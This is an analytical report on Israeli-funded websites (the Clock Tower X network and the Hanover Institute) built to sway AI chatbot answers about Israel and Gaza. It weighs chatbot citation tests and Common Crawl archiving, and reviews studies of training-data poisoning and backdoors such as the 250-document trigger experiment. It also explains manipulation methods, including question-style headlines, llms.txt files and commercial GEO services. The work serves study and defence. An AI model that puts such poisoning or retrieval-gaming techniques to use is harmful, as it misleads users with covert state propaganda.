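| March 2026 | Washington Examiner | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Not given | Not given | No citations |
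| April 2026 | Axios | ChatGPT | About Israel and Hamas, with wording from one of the sites | One search | No citations |
| July 2026 | Drop Site News | Perplexity | Whether closer military cooperation with Israel benefits the US | One answer described | "Yes", with Allyvia as the top source |
| July 2026 | Drop Site News | Copilot | Not given with the result | Not given with the result | Cited the network's sites |
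| July 2026 | Drop Site News | All five | The latest news from Paxpoint | One result described for each | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini disclosed the Israeli backing; Perplexity and Copilot did not |

### No citations in March and April

In March 2026, the Washington Examiner tried to get ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to cite the network's sites, and none did. Since it was deliberately seeking citations, this suggests that the sites were hard to bring up at the time, when the oldest were about five months old. But the article doesn't include the prompts, and a question about Israel's war aims would be a very different test from one about an obscure gas deal. It also doesn't mention whether the chatbots searched the web, and without a search they wouldn't have cited any site.

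Axios ran a ChatGPT search about Israel and Hamas, using language from one of the sites. Using a site's wording should make the site easier to find in a search that compares meaning, but ChatGPT may have dropped that wording when it turned the question into search queries. A small publisher also faces strong competition on this subject. Fact Signal, for example, has a page arguing that a global consensus supports Hamas's designation as a terrorist group, but governments, encyclopedias and news agencies have written about that designation for decades.

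One search is not enough to contradict the claim by Parscale's team that popular chatbots were already using the sites. The team could have settled the matter by publishing the questions and answers behind its claim.

### Perplexity and Copilot in July

Drop Site News asked Perplexity, "Is it beneficial for the US to enhance military cooperation with Israel?" Perplexity answered only "Yes." The first source it listed was Allyvia, the Clock Tower site about the benefits of the alliance for Americans.

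The question suited the site well. Allyvia has published an article called "The Economic and Security Benefits of U.S. Support for Israel", as YAC News points out, and the title nearly restates the question. Critics of American military aid are more likely to write about its cost, its legality or the people killed with American weapons, so their pages would match a question about benefits less closely. Drop Site could have checked whether the wording mattered by also asking whether the United States should reduce its military cooperation with Israel. If Allyvia had come first for both questions, the wording would be a less likely explanation for its ranking.

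The question was also not about Gaza, although Drop Site's headline was. Far fewer pages probably competed to answer the question than would for a question on Gaza, so a site that comes first for it may not appear at all for one about Gaza.

Drop Site's text mentions the Copilot result in one sentence and does not give the question asked, so it is hard to tell whether Copilot cited the network on a contested subject or a minor one.

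These results don't conflict with the earlier ones, because Perplexity runs a search for every question, which gives a small site more chances to appear than it has on a chatbot that sometimes doesn't search. The July tests are also not evidence that the network's reach grew after the spring. Drop Site News wrote that American users were "increasingly likely" to receive answers manipulated by Parscale, but showing an increase in citations would require putting the same questions to the same chatbot at two different times. No chatbot is known to have gone from not citing the sites to citing them.

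Some of this detail disappeared as the story spread. Democracy Now!'s *Trump’s Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026) described the sites as aimed at "AI chatbots like Claude or ChatGPT" and said in the next sentence that "one chatbot" had answered "Yes". Listeners could easily have assumed that this was Claude or ChatGPT, but neither had cited the network in a published test.

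### Asking about a site by name

In its other test, Drop Site News asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini pointed out that the site was part of an Israeli influence operation, but Perplexity and Copilot did not.

This test measured only disclosure. When a user names Paxpoint, the chatbot will almost certainly look for that site, so finding it in the answer isn't evidence of how often it comes up in other conversations.

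A chatbot can also more easily identify who is behind Paxpoint when the user names the site. By July, Axios, the Examiner and Sludge had all reported on the network, so a search for "Paxpoint" could return their articles along with the site itself. The chatbot would then not need the notice at the bottom of Paxpoint's pages. If a user asks an ordinary question about Israel, the search is unlikely to return articles about Parscale's contract, and the chatbot may receive only a passage from the middle of a Paxpoint article, without the notice.

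The failures are therefore more informative than the successes. Perplexity and Copilot left out the Israeli backing when they had the best opportunity to find it, so they would probably do no better with ordinary questions. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini might still leave it out when Paxpoint is one of ten sources for an answer about a ceasefire. Drop Site quotes only one ordinary question, and YAC News notes that the one-word answer gave no sign of the site's government funding. Perplexity told Drop Site that it provides links so that people can go to the original text, but in this case readers would have to scroll to the bottom of that text to learn about the backing.

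In a larger test on a different subject, chatbots rarely disclosed that a source was partisan when nobody asked about it. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard examined 168 answers from seven chatbots to questions about American elections. Of these, 81 (48.2%) cited partisan sites that looked like local news, and only one identified a cited site as partisan. NewsGuard sells reliability ratings for news sources, so it has a commercial interest in this finding, but one in 81 is still very low. The comparison with Paxpoint is loose because a partisan site may have no notice for a chatbot to find, while every Clock Tower page has one.

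### Tests since July and the claim about ChatGPT

No one appears to have published a test of the Clock Tower sites after 28 July 2026, or to have repeated Drop Site's questions. Researchers have continued to test chatbots on propaganda from other governments. Huo reported one such test in August, but none of its 30 questions was about Israeli narratives.

Some later articles credit the network with more than these tests found. In October, YAC News summarized both Parscale's contract and that of Piro, another firm working for Israel, and then wrote that "Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT have cited the material." That is true only if "the material" covers both campaigns. Politico found the ChatGPT citations in an investigation, and Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reported that they were to pages from the Hanover Institute, Piro's website. The YAC News article makes a narrower claim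 in its opening section, which credits the Clock Tower campaign with citations from "at least two commercial chatbots".

No published test has shown ChatGPT citing a Clock Tower site in answer to an ordinary question. In the known tests, it did not cite the sites either time in the spring, and it disclosed the Israeli backing when asked about Paxpoint. It may well have cited the sites in unreported conversations.

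In August, Responsible Statecraft wrote that Drop Site had found Copilot and Gemini in particular to be "successfully trained" on the sites, and that other chatbots cited the sites "frequently". Citations can't confirm that a chatbot was trained on the sites. Showing that chatbots cite them frequently would require a citation rate, and the known examples are one answer from Perplexity and Drop Site's sentence about Copilot.

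Articles like these will become harder to interpret as Israel funds more websites. Thakker (2026) reported in *Israel Is Funding AI Chatbot Propaganda* that IsraelFact.com had published at least 119 articles in a month, each with a question as its headline. A report that a chatbot cited "Israeli propaganda" is of little use for judging Parscale's work unless it names the site.

### What a few tries can establish

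Suppose a site appears in 5% of a chatbot's answers to a certain kind of question. Each answer then has a 95% chance of missing it. If the tries are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the site's true rate and n is the number of tries. For 20 tries this is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. A tester who asked 20 questions would therefore come away with nothing 36% of the time, even though the site was reaching one answer in 20.

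| True rate | All miss in 1 try | All miss in 5 tries | All miss in 20 tries | All miss in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Axios's single search would have had an even chance of finding no citation if ChatGPT had cited the sites in half of such answers. Twenty searches in a row without a citation would be good evidence against any citation rate above about 14%, because at that rate 95% of 20-search tests would find at least one. Ruling out a 5% rate by the same standard would take 59 searches in a row without a citation.

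Even a citation rate of 1% could be important. If a million people asked a chatbot about Israel in a month, 10,000 would get an answer that cited the network, far more than the few hundred people who visit most of the sites directly. To rule out a rate that low, a test would need 299 answers in a row that didn't cite the network.

The calculation also assumes that each try uses a new question, drawn at random from all those people might ask. Repeating one question is much less useful than asking many different ones. If a chatbot always cites the site for one question in 20 and never for the rest, a tester who picks one question at random and asks it 20 times has a 95% chance of missing the site, not 36%. Copilot's citations of the Pravda network were close to this pattern.

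It is just as hard to estimate how often chatbots cite a site from a single citation. Drop Site's result proves that Perplexity had not excluded Allyvia and that its search could find it and rank it above every other source on the list. It also proves that a site with so few readers can get into a chatbot's answer. But the same result would occur occasionally if the true citation rate were 5% and usually if it were 90%.

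If a chatbot cites a site in 5% of its answers, a reporter who asks 20 different questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one citation, and that answer is the one most likely to appear in the article. There is no indication that Drop Site left out failed attempts, but readers can't estimate the citation rate without knowing how many attempts failed.

A test of another network produced a more useful result. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes how NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the US House of Representatives. In 19 of its responses, about half, the chatbot cited sites that looked like local news but promoted Democratic candidates. One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published only 16 stories, all about the same candidate. With roughly 40 responses, the true rate for such questions is probably between a third and two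 thirds, a wide range but enough to show that the citations weren't a fluke.

NPR's result also shows that ChatGPT cites obscure partisan sites when a question is narrow enough, so the Examiner's and Axios's tests did not fail because ChatGPT never cites such sites. A question about the views of one district's House candidates has far fewer competing pages than one about Israel and Hamas.

NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that anyone who repeats one of its audits weeks or months later will probably get different answers, and lists the user's subscription, location and language among the reasons. Anthropic similarly told the Washington Examiner that Claude's results can vary at any given time because it relies on outside services to search the web. Companies may also rank a site lower after a bad result. If someone asked Perplexity Drop Site's question today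 and Allyvia did not appear, that would not prove the original result wrong.

### Why a citation does not show that the answer changed

Perplexity might have answered "Yes" even without Allyvia. Parscale told the Washington Examiner that the facts his sites publish are "fully aligned with longstanding U.S. policy". If he is right, Perplexity could have drawn much the same case for the alliance from U.S. government pages or its model's training data.

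The answer, "Yes", is too short to show whether the site influenced it. A longer answer might have repeated an unusual statistic or argument from the site, which would suggest where it came from. The order of the sources doesn't help much either, because the first source listed is not necessarily the one that most influenced the answer.

Chatbots' source lists are also unreliable in general. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search tools and concluded that all were bad at citing news. Some links led to copies of an article instead of the original, and others were made up.

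The citation could still have done harm even if it did not change the chatbot's answer. A user who saw "Yes" and a professional-looking source may have trusted the answer more than one with no source, or may have clicked the link and read the site.

### A test that could show an effect

Researchers could test whether the network changes chatbots' answers by running a larger version of GDI's small comparison of Claude's answers with and without certain sites.

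The first step is finding out which pages belong to the campaign. This is unusually easy because Clock Tower X has already done much of the work by filing its articles with the Justice Department. Most audits start from a chatbot's answers and can't tell who produced the pages it cited, according to *GEOHunter* (2026), a study of a commercial GEO network. *GEOHunter* mapped the network first and then looked for its articles in the sources and text of chatbots' answers.

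The researcher would then write the questions and publish them before collecting any answers, so that nobody could choose the most striking ones afterwards. Sixty questions would be reasonable. Half could be common questions about Gaza, Israel and Iran, and half could be narrow questions that particular Clock Tower articles address, such as what "open-air prison" means. The researcher should report the two halves separately, because the common questions are a better guide to what most users see, and the narrow ones to what the campaign can achieve under good conditions. Each question should be neutral or have versions that lean each way. Another 20 questions on subjects that the sites never cover would serve as a check, since blocking the sites should not change those answers.

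The researcher would ask the chatbot each question six times with the sites available and six times with them blocked, starting a new conversation each time. The main questions would produce 360 answers in each group. If 30% of answers supported Israel's position on a disputed point without the sites and 40% did so with them, a test of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That chance would be somewhat lower if answers to the same question were very similar, and adding questions would then help more than adding repetitions. The researcher would also record the date, model, account type, location and whether the chatbot searched.

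Blocking the sites is the hardest part for an outside researcher. The developer version of Claude's search tool accepts a list of domains to exclude. For a chatbot without that option, the researcher could give the underlying model a fixed set of search results, once with a Clock Tower page and once with the next-best page in its place. Replacing the page is better than removing it, because a search that missed the Clock Tower page would have returned another page instead.

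The second method measures only what happens after a page has been retrieved, so the researcher would need to multiply its result by the retrieval rate. If the sites were retrieved for 10% of answers and changed 20% of those, they would change 2% of all answers. The result also might not apply to the consumer product, since Siskind found different citation rates in the chat and programming interfaces.

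The people scoring the answers should not know which group each answer came from or see its source list. They would record whether each answer agreed with the network's position, which facts it included and whether it attributed disputed claims to anyone. They could also look for arguments that are rare elsewhere. For instance, Sludge found an article in the network that presented the bombing of Iran's Interior Ministry as an advance for human rights. If that argument appeared in several answers when the sites were available and in none when they were blocked, the network would be the likely source.

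Restoring the source lists to the same answers would show how often the chatbot cited the network and how often it disclosed who was behind the network. The test would measure only the effect of retrieval, because anything the model had learned from the sites in training would affect both groups of answers.

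## Whether the sites reached AI training data, January 2026 onward

Common Crawl, a free web archive that many AI developers use, began saving pages from the Clock Tower network in early 2026. *How does Israeli propaganda creep into AI answers about Gaza?* (2026), an explainer from the independent Arab media platform NoonPost, reports that Drop Site News found 912 copies made between January and June. This is good evidence that developers could have trained on the pages, but much weaker evidence that any of them did.

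### The 912 copies

Drop Site made the count with Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, which searched Common Crawl's monthly archives for the network's sites. The outlet then checked a sample by hand, according to the reprint in Correio do Brasil. Counting with a chatbot is risky, but others can check the result by looking up the same sites in Common Crawl's public index.

Paxpoint had the most copies, with 220, followed by Allyvia with 158, Fact Signal with 108 and Cognitura with 106. The remaining 320 came from the network's other sites.

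These are saved copies, and Common Crawl returns to pages it has saved before, so an article it saved every month from January to June would count six times. A site's homepage and contact page count too. Common Crawl also keeps records of failed requests and of visits to robots.txt files. If Drop Site's search included those records, the number of readable pages would be lower.

Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes an archive of 2.2 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains, collected in two weeks. A thousand pages would be about one in 2.2 million. The network's share of a typical monthly archive was probably smaller, because 912 copies over six months average 152 a month, or about one page in 14 million.

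The sites don't stand out among ordinary websites either. Drop Site News itself called their pages "a drop in the bucket". The average domain in the November archive had 64 pages, while the ten sites that Drop Site counted averaged about 15 copies a month each, and Paxpoint about 37. A few huge websites raise the average for all domains, so the comparison doesn't show that the Clock Tower sites were unusually small, but Common Crawl clearly wasn't saving an unusually large number of copies from them.

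The disinformation experts who thought the campaign was working had reviewed both Drop Site's chatbot queries and its analysis of training data. Their conclusion isn't separate evidence about training, because the citations that the queries turned up, which are a sign of retrieval, could justify it on their own.

### Questions asked without a visible search

Drop Site also tried to find out whether chatbots had already been trained on the network's material. According to NoonPost, it asked questions that did not appear to set off a live search. It found the strongest signs of prior training on the material in Gemini and Copilot and some signs in Perplexity, but no such pattern in ChatGPT or Claude.

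This is probably the basis for Responsible Statecraft's claim, which Common Dreams also carried, that Copilot and Gemini had been trained on the sites. But retrieval could explain the same pattern.

In another Drop Site test, about the benefits of technological cooperation between the United States and Israel, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity all cited the network's sites. Gemini thus became the third chatbot known to have cited them, and the three chatbots with signs of prior knowledge were the same three whose searches had found the sites. A chatbot that searches without showing it, or reads a copy stored in a search index, can look as if it is answering from memory. In GDI's earlier tests of Claude on Russian claims, some searches had left no citations.

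Copilot's and Perplexity's use of other companies' models is another reason to doubt that the chatbots learned the material in training. Microsoft has long built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, and Perplexity uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. If those models had learned the material in training, ChatGPT and Claude should have shown signs of it too. This argument isn't conclusive, since Microsoft and Perplexity may have used other models, or different versions of the ones Drop Site tested.

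The first sites appeared in October 2025, and Common Crawl started saving them a few months later. For a chatbot to have learned from those copies by July 2026, a company would have had to collect the text, train a model on it and release the model in only about half a year. AI companies' own crawlers could have reached the sites earlier, but no model with a training cutoff before October 2025 could have learned from them.

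If a chatbot's training data included information about Paxpoint, that information may have come from news coverage rather than from the site itself. Sludge, Axios and the Washington Examiner all wrote about the network in the first four months of 2026. A model trained on those articles would also have learned that Israel was paying for the site.

### From the archive to a model

A developer has to choose to use Common Crawl before the archive's copies of the sites can enter a model's training data. DFRLab describes Common Crawl as most important for models built outside the leading companies, which run their own crawlers and disclose little about which sources they use. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, for example, lists public web pages, data from other companies, material from paid contractors, conversations of users who had agreed to share them, and text generated by AI,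 but not individual websites. Whether a Clock Tower page is in Common Crawl therefore does not establish whether Anthropic obtained it.

The next step, filtering, may not remove many of this network's articles. Quality filters mostly test whether a page looks well written, and an article in correct English with headings and footnotes should pass more easily than the Pravda network's machine translations. The features meant to attract chatbots' searches could also help the articles pass. Companies also filter out harmful content, but a one-sided article about aid convoys is unlikely to count as harmful.

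A developer could easily keep the network out of its training data. The Examiner published the names of 11 sites, and every page has the same notice about Clock Tower X and the State of Israel, so searching for that sentence would find the pages. DFRLab recommends auditing archives like Common Crawl for this kind of material before training. It expects smaller developers and those who release open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to be the least careful.

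However, the notice may be removed before training. Developers usually extract the main text of a web page and discard menus and footers, which don't help teach a model to write. A model could therefore be trained on a Clock Tower article without the disclosure of who paid for it.

The next step is removing duplicates. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's method in unusual detail. Meta kept only the most recent copy of each web address, then looked for nearly identical documents at different addresses. Those rules would reduce six monthly copies of a Paxpoint article to one, and the 912 copies to one per distinct page. Anthropic's system card also mentions removing duplicates but doesn't explain how.

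In the last step, developers decide how much weight to give each source. They may show a model an encyclopedia several times and an ordinary web page once or not at all. Developers of current commercial models keep these weightings secret, so an outsider who knew that a Clock Tower page had passed every filter would still not know how much weight it received.

### Why both 80% and 60% are quoted for GPT-3

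To show how important Common Crawl is, Drop Site wrote that the archive had supplied 80% of the tokens (the words and pieces of words that an LLM reads) for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Other accounts put the figure at 60%. Both numbers come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Brown and colleagues at OpenAI.

OpenAI collected 499 billion tokens for GPT-3, of which 410 billion, or 82%, came from Common Crawl. It trained the model on 300 billion tokens, of which 180 billion, or 60%, came from Common Crawl. It therefore used less than half of the Common Crawl text it had kept, but it used its 3 billion Wikipedia tokens more than three times.

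OpenAI got the 410 billion tokens by filtering 45 terabytes of Common Crawl text down to 570 gigabytes, or about 1%. If a developer treated the 912 Clock Tower copies like the average text in that collection, about nine would pass the filter and the developer would train the model on about four. The real number could be higher, because OpenAI's filter favored pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and articles recommended by Reddit users. A tidy article about Israeli gas exports resembles those more than the average web page does.

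The 80% figure is accurate for the text that OpenAI collected, but it overstates Common Crawl's share of training. It is also weak evidence about the models people use now, because it dates from 2020. Since then, OpenAI has introduced its own crawler and signed licensing agreements with news publishers, and developers in general have come to use much more AI-written text. Common Crawl may still be a large source for some current models.

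### The study of 250 documents

Drop Site News responded to the "drop in the bucket" problem by arguing that a campaign may not need many pages. It cited an October 2025 study by Anthropic and two British partners, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to create a "backdoor" in an LLM of any size tested. The comparison sounds alarming because Common Crawl has more than three times that many copies of Clock Tower pages.

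A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model shows only when it meets a particular trigger. Alexandra Souly and colleagues used the word SUDO in angle brackets as the trigger. Each malicious document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to learn that gibberish comes after the trigger.

They added 100, 250 or 500 of these documents to the training data of models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Parameters are the internal numbers a model adjusts as it learns. One hundred documents did not work reliably. With 250, models of all four sizes produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

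Bigger models were no harder to attack. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents were a much smaller share of its training data, only 0.00016%. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models safer.

The rare trigger is probably a large part of the explanation. Suppose a publisher has *n* pages about a subject in the training data and everyone else has *m*. The publisher's share of the text on that subject is

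share = n / (n + m)

Almost nobody else writes the trigger, so *m* is close to zero and the share is close to 100%, whether the model is trained on a billion other pages or a trillion. The extra pages are about other things, so they don't teach the model to follow the trigger with anything but gibberish.

A result about a nearly unique word doesn't carry over to Gaza, because news organizations cover the war every day. If the training data had a million other pages on the war, 912 Clock Tower pages would make up 0.09% of the pages on the subject, and a larger collection would probably contain even more pages by other publishers. For a little-known organization with 20 other pages about it, five Clock Tower pages would make up 20%. These numbers are only illustrations, and a model's answers don't depend only on how many pages support each side.

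The researchers could measure their success precisely because gibberish is obvious. It would be much harder to tell that a chatbot had become slightly more likely to call an Israeli operation self-defense, and post-training might remove that change anyway. When Anthropic published the study, it cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more complex behavior.

DFRLab went further than the study when it wrote that 250 documents could compromise the answers of "even very large" models. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, while the model DFRLab tested has 405 billion.

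The study may, in one respect, make an attack look harder than it would be for Clock Tower X. The researchers added documents full of random tokens directly to the training data, but a good quality filter would probably catch them. The Clock Tower articles look like ordinary web writing, so they would have a better chance of passing the filter.

### Changing what a model says about a familiar subject

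Two other studies came closer to what the campaign would have to do, because they tried to change a model's ordinary answers without a trigger. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Yiming Zhang and colleagues tried, among other things, to make models prefer one product to another or get a factual comparison wrong. When malicious text made up 0.1% of the training data, the effect was still measurable after post-training. That share of Common Crawl's November archive would be 2.2 million pages.

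Daniel Alber and colleagues needed much less in a study of medical misinformation published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with false articles about vaccines, a subject with plenty of accurate material, and the model produced 4.8% more harmful content. In the November archive, 0.001% would be 22,000 pages, about 24 times the number of Clock Tower copies that Drop Site found over six months.

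The same result looks more worrying when measured by the number of documents. Alber and colleagues used only about 2,000 false articles, which cost $5 to generate, and a firm with Clock Tower X's budget could easily publish that many. Their effect on a commercial model's opinions would depend on whether their share of the training data matters more than their absolute number. Commercial models are trained on many times more text than the 100 billion tokens in the vaccine experiment, so 2,000 articles would have far less effect if the share matters more. If the absolute number matters more, as in the backdoor study, the sites are not far from a level that had a small effect.

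Both studies also used models much smaller than those behind the main chatbots, and the malicious text was certain to be in the training data. Clock Tower X would first have to get its pages into that data. Most of its articles are selective accounts of real events, which are harder for researchers to score than a false claim about a vaccine.

### DFRLab's audit of the Pravda network

The closest comparison is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for articles from the network's English-language site and found 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The later figure is about 44 times the number of Clock Tower copies that Drop Site counted.

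DFRLab attributes this partly to how the operators set up the site. Its robots.txt file directs crawlers to a sitemap, a list of the site's pages, which makes the whole site quick to copy. Even so, the site was growing much faster than Common Crawl was saving it.

DFRLab predicted that this much propaganda "will almost certainly skew" future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but it could not test the prediction. To look for memorized text, it needed a base model, one that has not gone through post-training, and few large base models are public. DFRLab chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed.

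The researchers therefore tested the model on older propaganda by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it could write the rest.

| Material | Copies in Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| RT article on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | Not reproduced |
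| Articles from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms that spread state media content | Pages without the article text | Not reproduced |
| Press release for a Chinese state TV documentary on the Iraq War, 2023 | Readable text | Reproduced almost word for word |
| English-language Pravda site | Roughly 40,000 by November 2025 | Too recent to test |

The RT result is strong evidence that state propaganda got into a major model's training data, because a model can't guess a long article word for word from its first sentence. DFRLab thinks the model memorized the article because Common Crawl had saved it so often. That may be wrong, because Meta's rule of keeping one copy per web address would have removed most of the repeats. The model is at least as likely to have memorized it because other websites had republished it with small changes. The press release was probably also repeated across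 many websites, since companies pay for that kind of distribution.

If so, a publisher that wants a model to memorize its text would benefit from other people copying it. The Clock Tower sites link to one another, but most of their articles seem to appear on only one site. The campaign is weaker in this respect than Russian state media, whose articles many other outlets repeat.

The number of archived pages was a poor predictor of whether the model would reproduce them. Common Crawl had nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them. DFRLab took this as a sign that archiving a page doesn't guarantee its inclusion in the training data. That is true, but the failed test doesn't prove that Meta left the pages out. Models reproduce only a small part of their training data, mostly passages that appeared many times, and they can learn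 an argument without memorizing its wording.

Memorization doesn't show that an article influences a chatbot's answers either. A model that can complete RT's article may also have been trained on dozens of articles debunking it, and a chatbot built on that model might reject the claim every time someone asks. DFRLab tested what the model had memorized, not how it answered questions about Ukraine.

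Glassbridge's article pages load their text with JavaScript, a programming language that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so it saved those pages without the articles. The press releases on Glassbridge's sites load without JavaScript, so the crawler did save their text, and the model could even supply the phone number of a company mentioned in one of them. A repeat of Drop Site's count would need to check that the saved copies contain text, since a model can't learn anything about Gaza from those that don't.

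DFRLab's method would work for the Clock Tower network once researchers have access to a large base model trained on text from 2026. The firm's filings with the Justice Department contain many of the articles in full. Researchers could give the model the opening sentences of 100 articles published before its training cutoff and 100 published after it, and compare how closely it continued each group. If it did much better on the older articles, that would be good evidence that it had trained on them. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could run this test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because they do not release the base models. They could also simply search their training data for the network's web addresses.

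## The Hanover Institute, a second campaign found in August 2026

On 14 August 2026, 17 days after Drop Site's report on the Clock Tower network, Politico reported that Israel was paying for another website that seemed to be aimed at chatbots. The site, called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, looks like an American think tank, but Piro, a New York media company working for the Israeli government, is behind it. Piro's contract is separate from Clock Tower X's and much smaller.

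Politico learned of the site from FARA filings and was the first to report on it, in its lobbying newsletter. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* examined the technology behind the site. On 26 August the Guardian published an investigation of the site's output, which Wullman (2026) summarized in *124 reports in nine days*.

### What the site published

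The Guardian counted 124 reports published between 6 and 14 August, totalling more than 560,000 words. Hanover published 73 of them, almost 354,000 words, on 12 and 13 August. None of the reports has a byline. Nearly every headline is a question someone might ask a chatbot, such as "Did Israel Expel Palestinians From Their Land?"

A person writing 2,000 words a day would need about 177 days to produce what Hanover published on those two days, so AI probably wrote most of it. 404 Media ran three articles through the detection program Pangram, which rated everything except the bibliographies as AI-written. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* describes a similar check in which another program, GPTZero, flagged 11 of 12 reports with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. Such programs make mistakes and these samples are small,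 but the results agree with each other and with the pace of publication. However, Hanover may have prepared some of the material earlier. Its study of YouTube videos, *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026), was originally dated 26 June, six weeks before the other reports began to appear.

404 Media also found an llms.txt file on the site. Such files are meant to make a site's content easier for LLMs to read. The file is good evidence that Hanover intended LLMs to read the site, though it doesn't show that any chatbot used the file. Alice Lee, an analyst at NewsGuard, told Responsible Statecraft that LLMs favor statistics and strong citations, and that the reports have both. She also thought the site imitated a typical American think tank very well, down to its red, white and blue colors.

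### How the reports handle evidence

Hanover's reports cite real sources, including UN agencies, the World Bank and Amnesty International, but according to 404 Media, the reports don't link to them. The Guardian found that the framing consistently favored Israel. In 20 of the 124 reports, for instance, Hanover answers accusations of genocide or apartheid from human rights groups by pointing out that no court has given a final verdict.

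The Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) opens the same way, with a count of "zero trials and zero convictions". The count is accurate but is little help in judging whether anyone committed war crimes. The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defense minister, Yoav Gallant, in November 2024. The court does not hold trials in the defendant's absence, so it cannot reach a verdict until someone hands them over, however strong or weak the evidence is.

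In 55 reports, Hanover attributes figures on casualties or aid to "a party to the events". Although it does this for both Israeli and Palestinian figures, the phrase probably casts more doubt on Palestinian claims, because the death toll in Gaza comes mainly from the territory's health ministry.

The long bibliographies can also make the research look broader than it is. Across 88 reports, Hanover cited 454 times a single 2022 study of antisemitic comments on the Facebook pages of British, French and German news outlets. Responsible Statecraft noticed that many reports end by connecting their subject to rising antisemitism, often citing the same few studies.

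Not everything on the site follows the Israeli government's line. Netanyahu has promoted the theory that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents, but one report calls the evidence for it "weak and full of exceptions". The study of YouTube videos is more convenient for Israel, finding contested claims in 19 of the 36 videos, most of them in line with the Palestinian narrative. That result depends on which claims Hanover classed as contested, and independent researchers would need to repeat the classification before anyone relied on the numbers.

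### From the government advertising agency to Piro

Piro's client is Havas Media Germany, acting for LAPAM, Israel's government advertising agency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026). The same Frankfurt branch of Havas pays Clock Tower X. The exhibit also names Eran Shayovich, the foreign ministry official who is Clock Tower X's main contact, as one of two officials dealing with Piro.

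Piro, Inc.'s *Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 June, lists the company's founders, Daniel Rosenberg and Timothy Piper, as equal owners. Rosenberg is a film producer who worked on Spike Lee's *Inside Man*. The company expected to reach the American public through websites and short videos, but had not yet chosen the websites.

Piro has disclosed two work orders. The first, dated 30 April, is for a $900,000 "Digital Storytelling Pilot". More than half of the money is for making videos, including $400,000 for crews, performers, locations, editing and other production costs. The order doesn't mention Hanover or chatbots.

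The second is for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative" worth $100,000, paid in two monthly installments. According to The Jerusalem Post, which dates the order to 20 July, it covers research, editorial work and distribution for Israel's foreign ministry. 404 Media gives the date as 20 June, but July is more likely because Piro reported the order to the Justice Department on 29 July as an addition to its agreement.

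The second order matches Hanover's work much more closely than the first, so $100,000 is the best available figure for the site's budget. If Piro spent all of it on the first 124 reports, they cost about $800 each. But the filings don't tie either order exclusively to Hanover, and some of the first order's money for research and strategy may have gone into the site. The filings also don't show who did the work. Hai Tran, a digital strategist, registered on 22 July as a Piro subcontractor with a flat fee of $50,000, but the registration doesn't mention Hanover.

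### What res.ai and Piro sell

Hanover's website uses res.ai, a commercial GEO service from the American startup Res. According to *Israel's flailing chatbot army* (Porath, 2026), an article in +972 Magazine, the service analyzes how chatbots find and present sources, then shows customers how to create content that chatbots are likely to treat as reliable and cite.

Accounts differ on how closely Res was involved. Calcalist's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* reports that Res built and operated the site. Porath writes only that the site was built with Res's service, and the Guardian, quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659*, describes it as "built on a commercial platform". If Res only supplied the platform, it may have had no part in choosing the subjects or writing the reports.

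Piro sells a similar service called AI Story Optimization. It maps the pages that chatbots read, including Reddit threads, YouTube transcripts and product reviews, and scores each by its influence on their answers. It then looks for places where a client's story is "thin, inconsistent, or missing" and strengthens the material there. This resembles searching for data voids, though many of Hanover's questions, such as whether Israel is committing genocide, already have extensive coverage.

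Rosenberg told Politico that Israel had hired Piro to counter misinformation and "put accurate, sourced facts into the public record." This is a reasonable defense against the charge that the site makes things up, since its sources are real. It is a weaker defense against the Guardian's complaint about framing, because a report can mislead with accurate facts, as the site's report on war crimes does.

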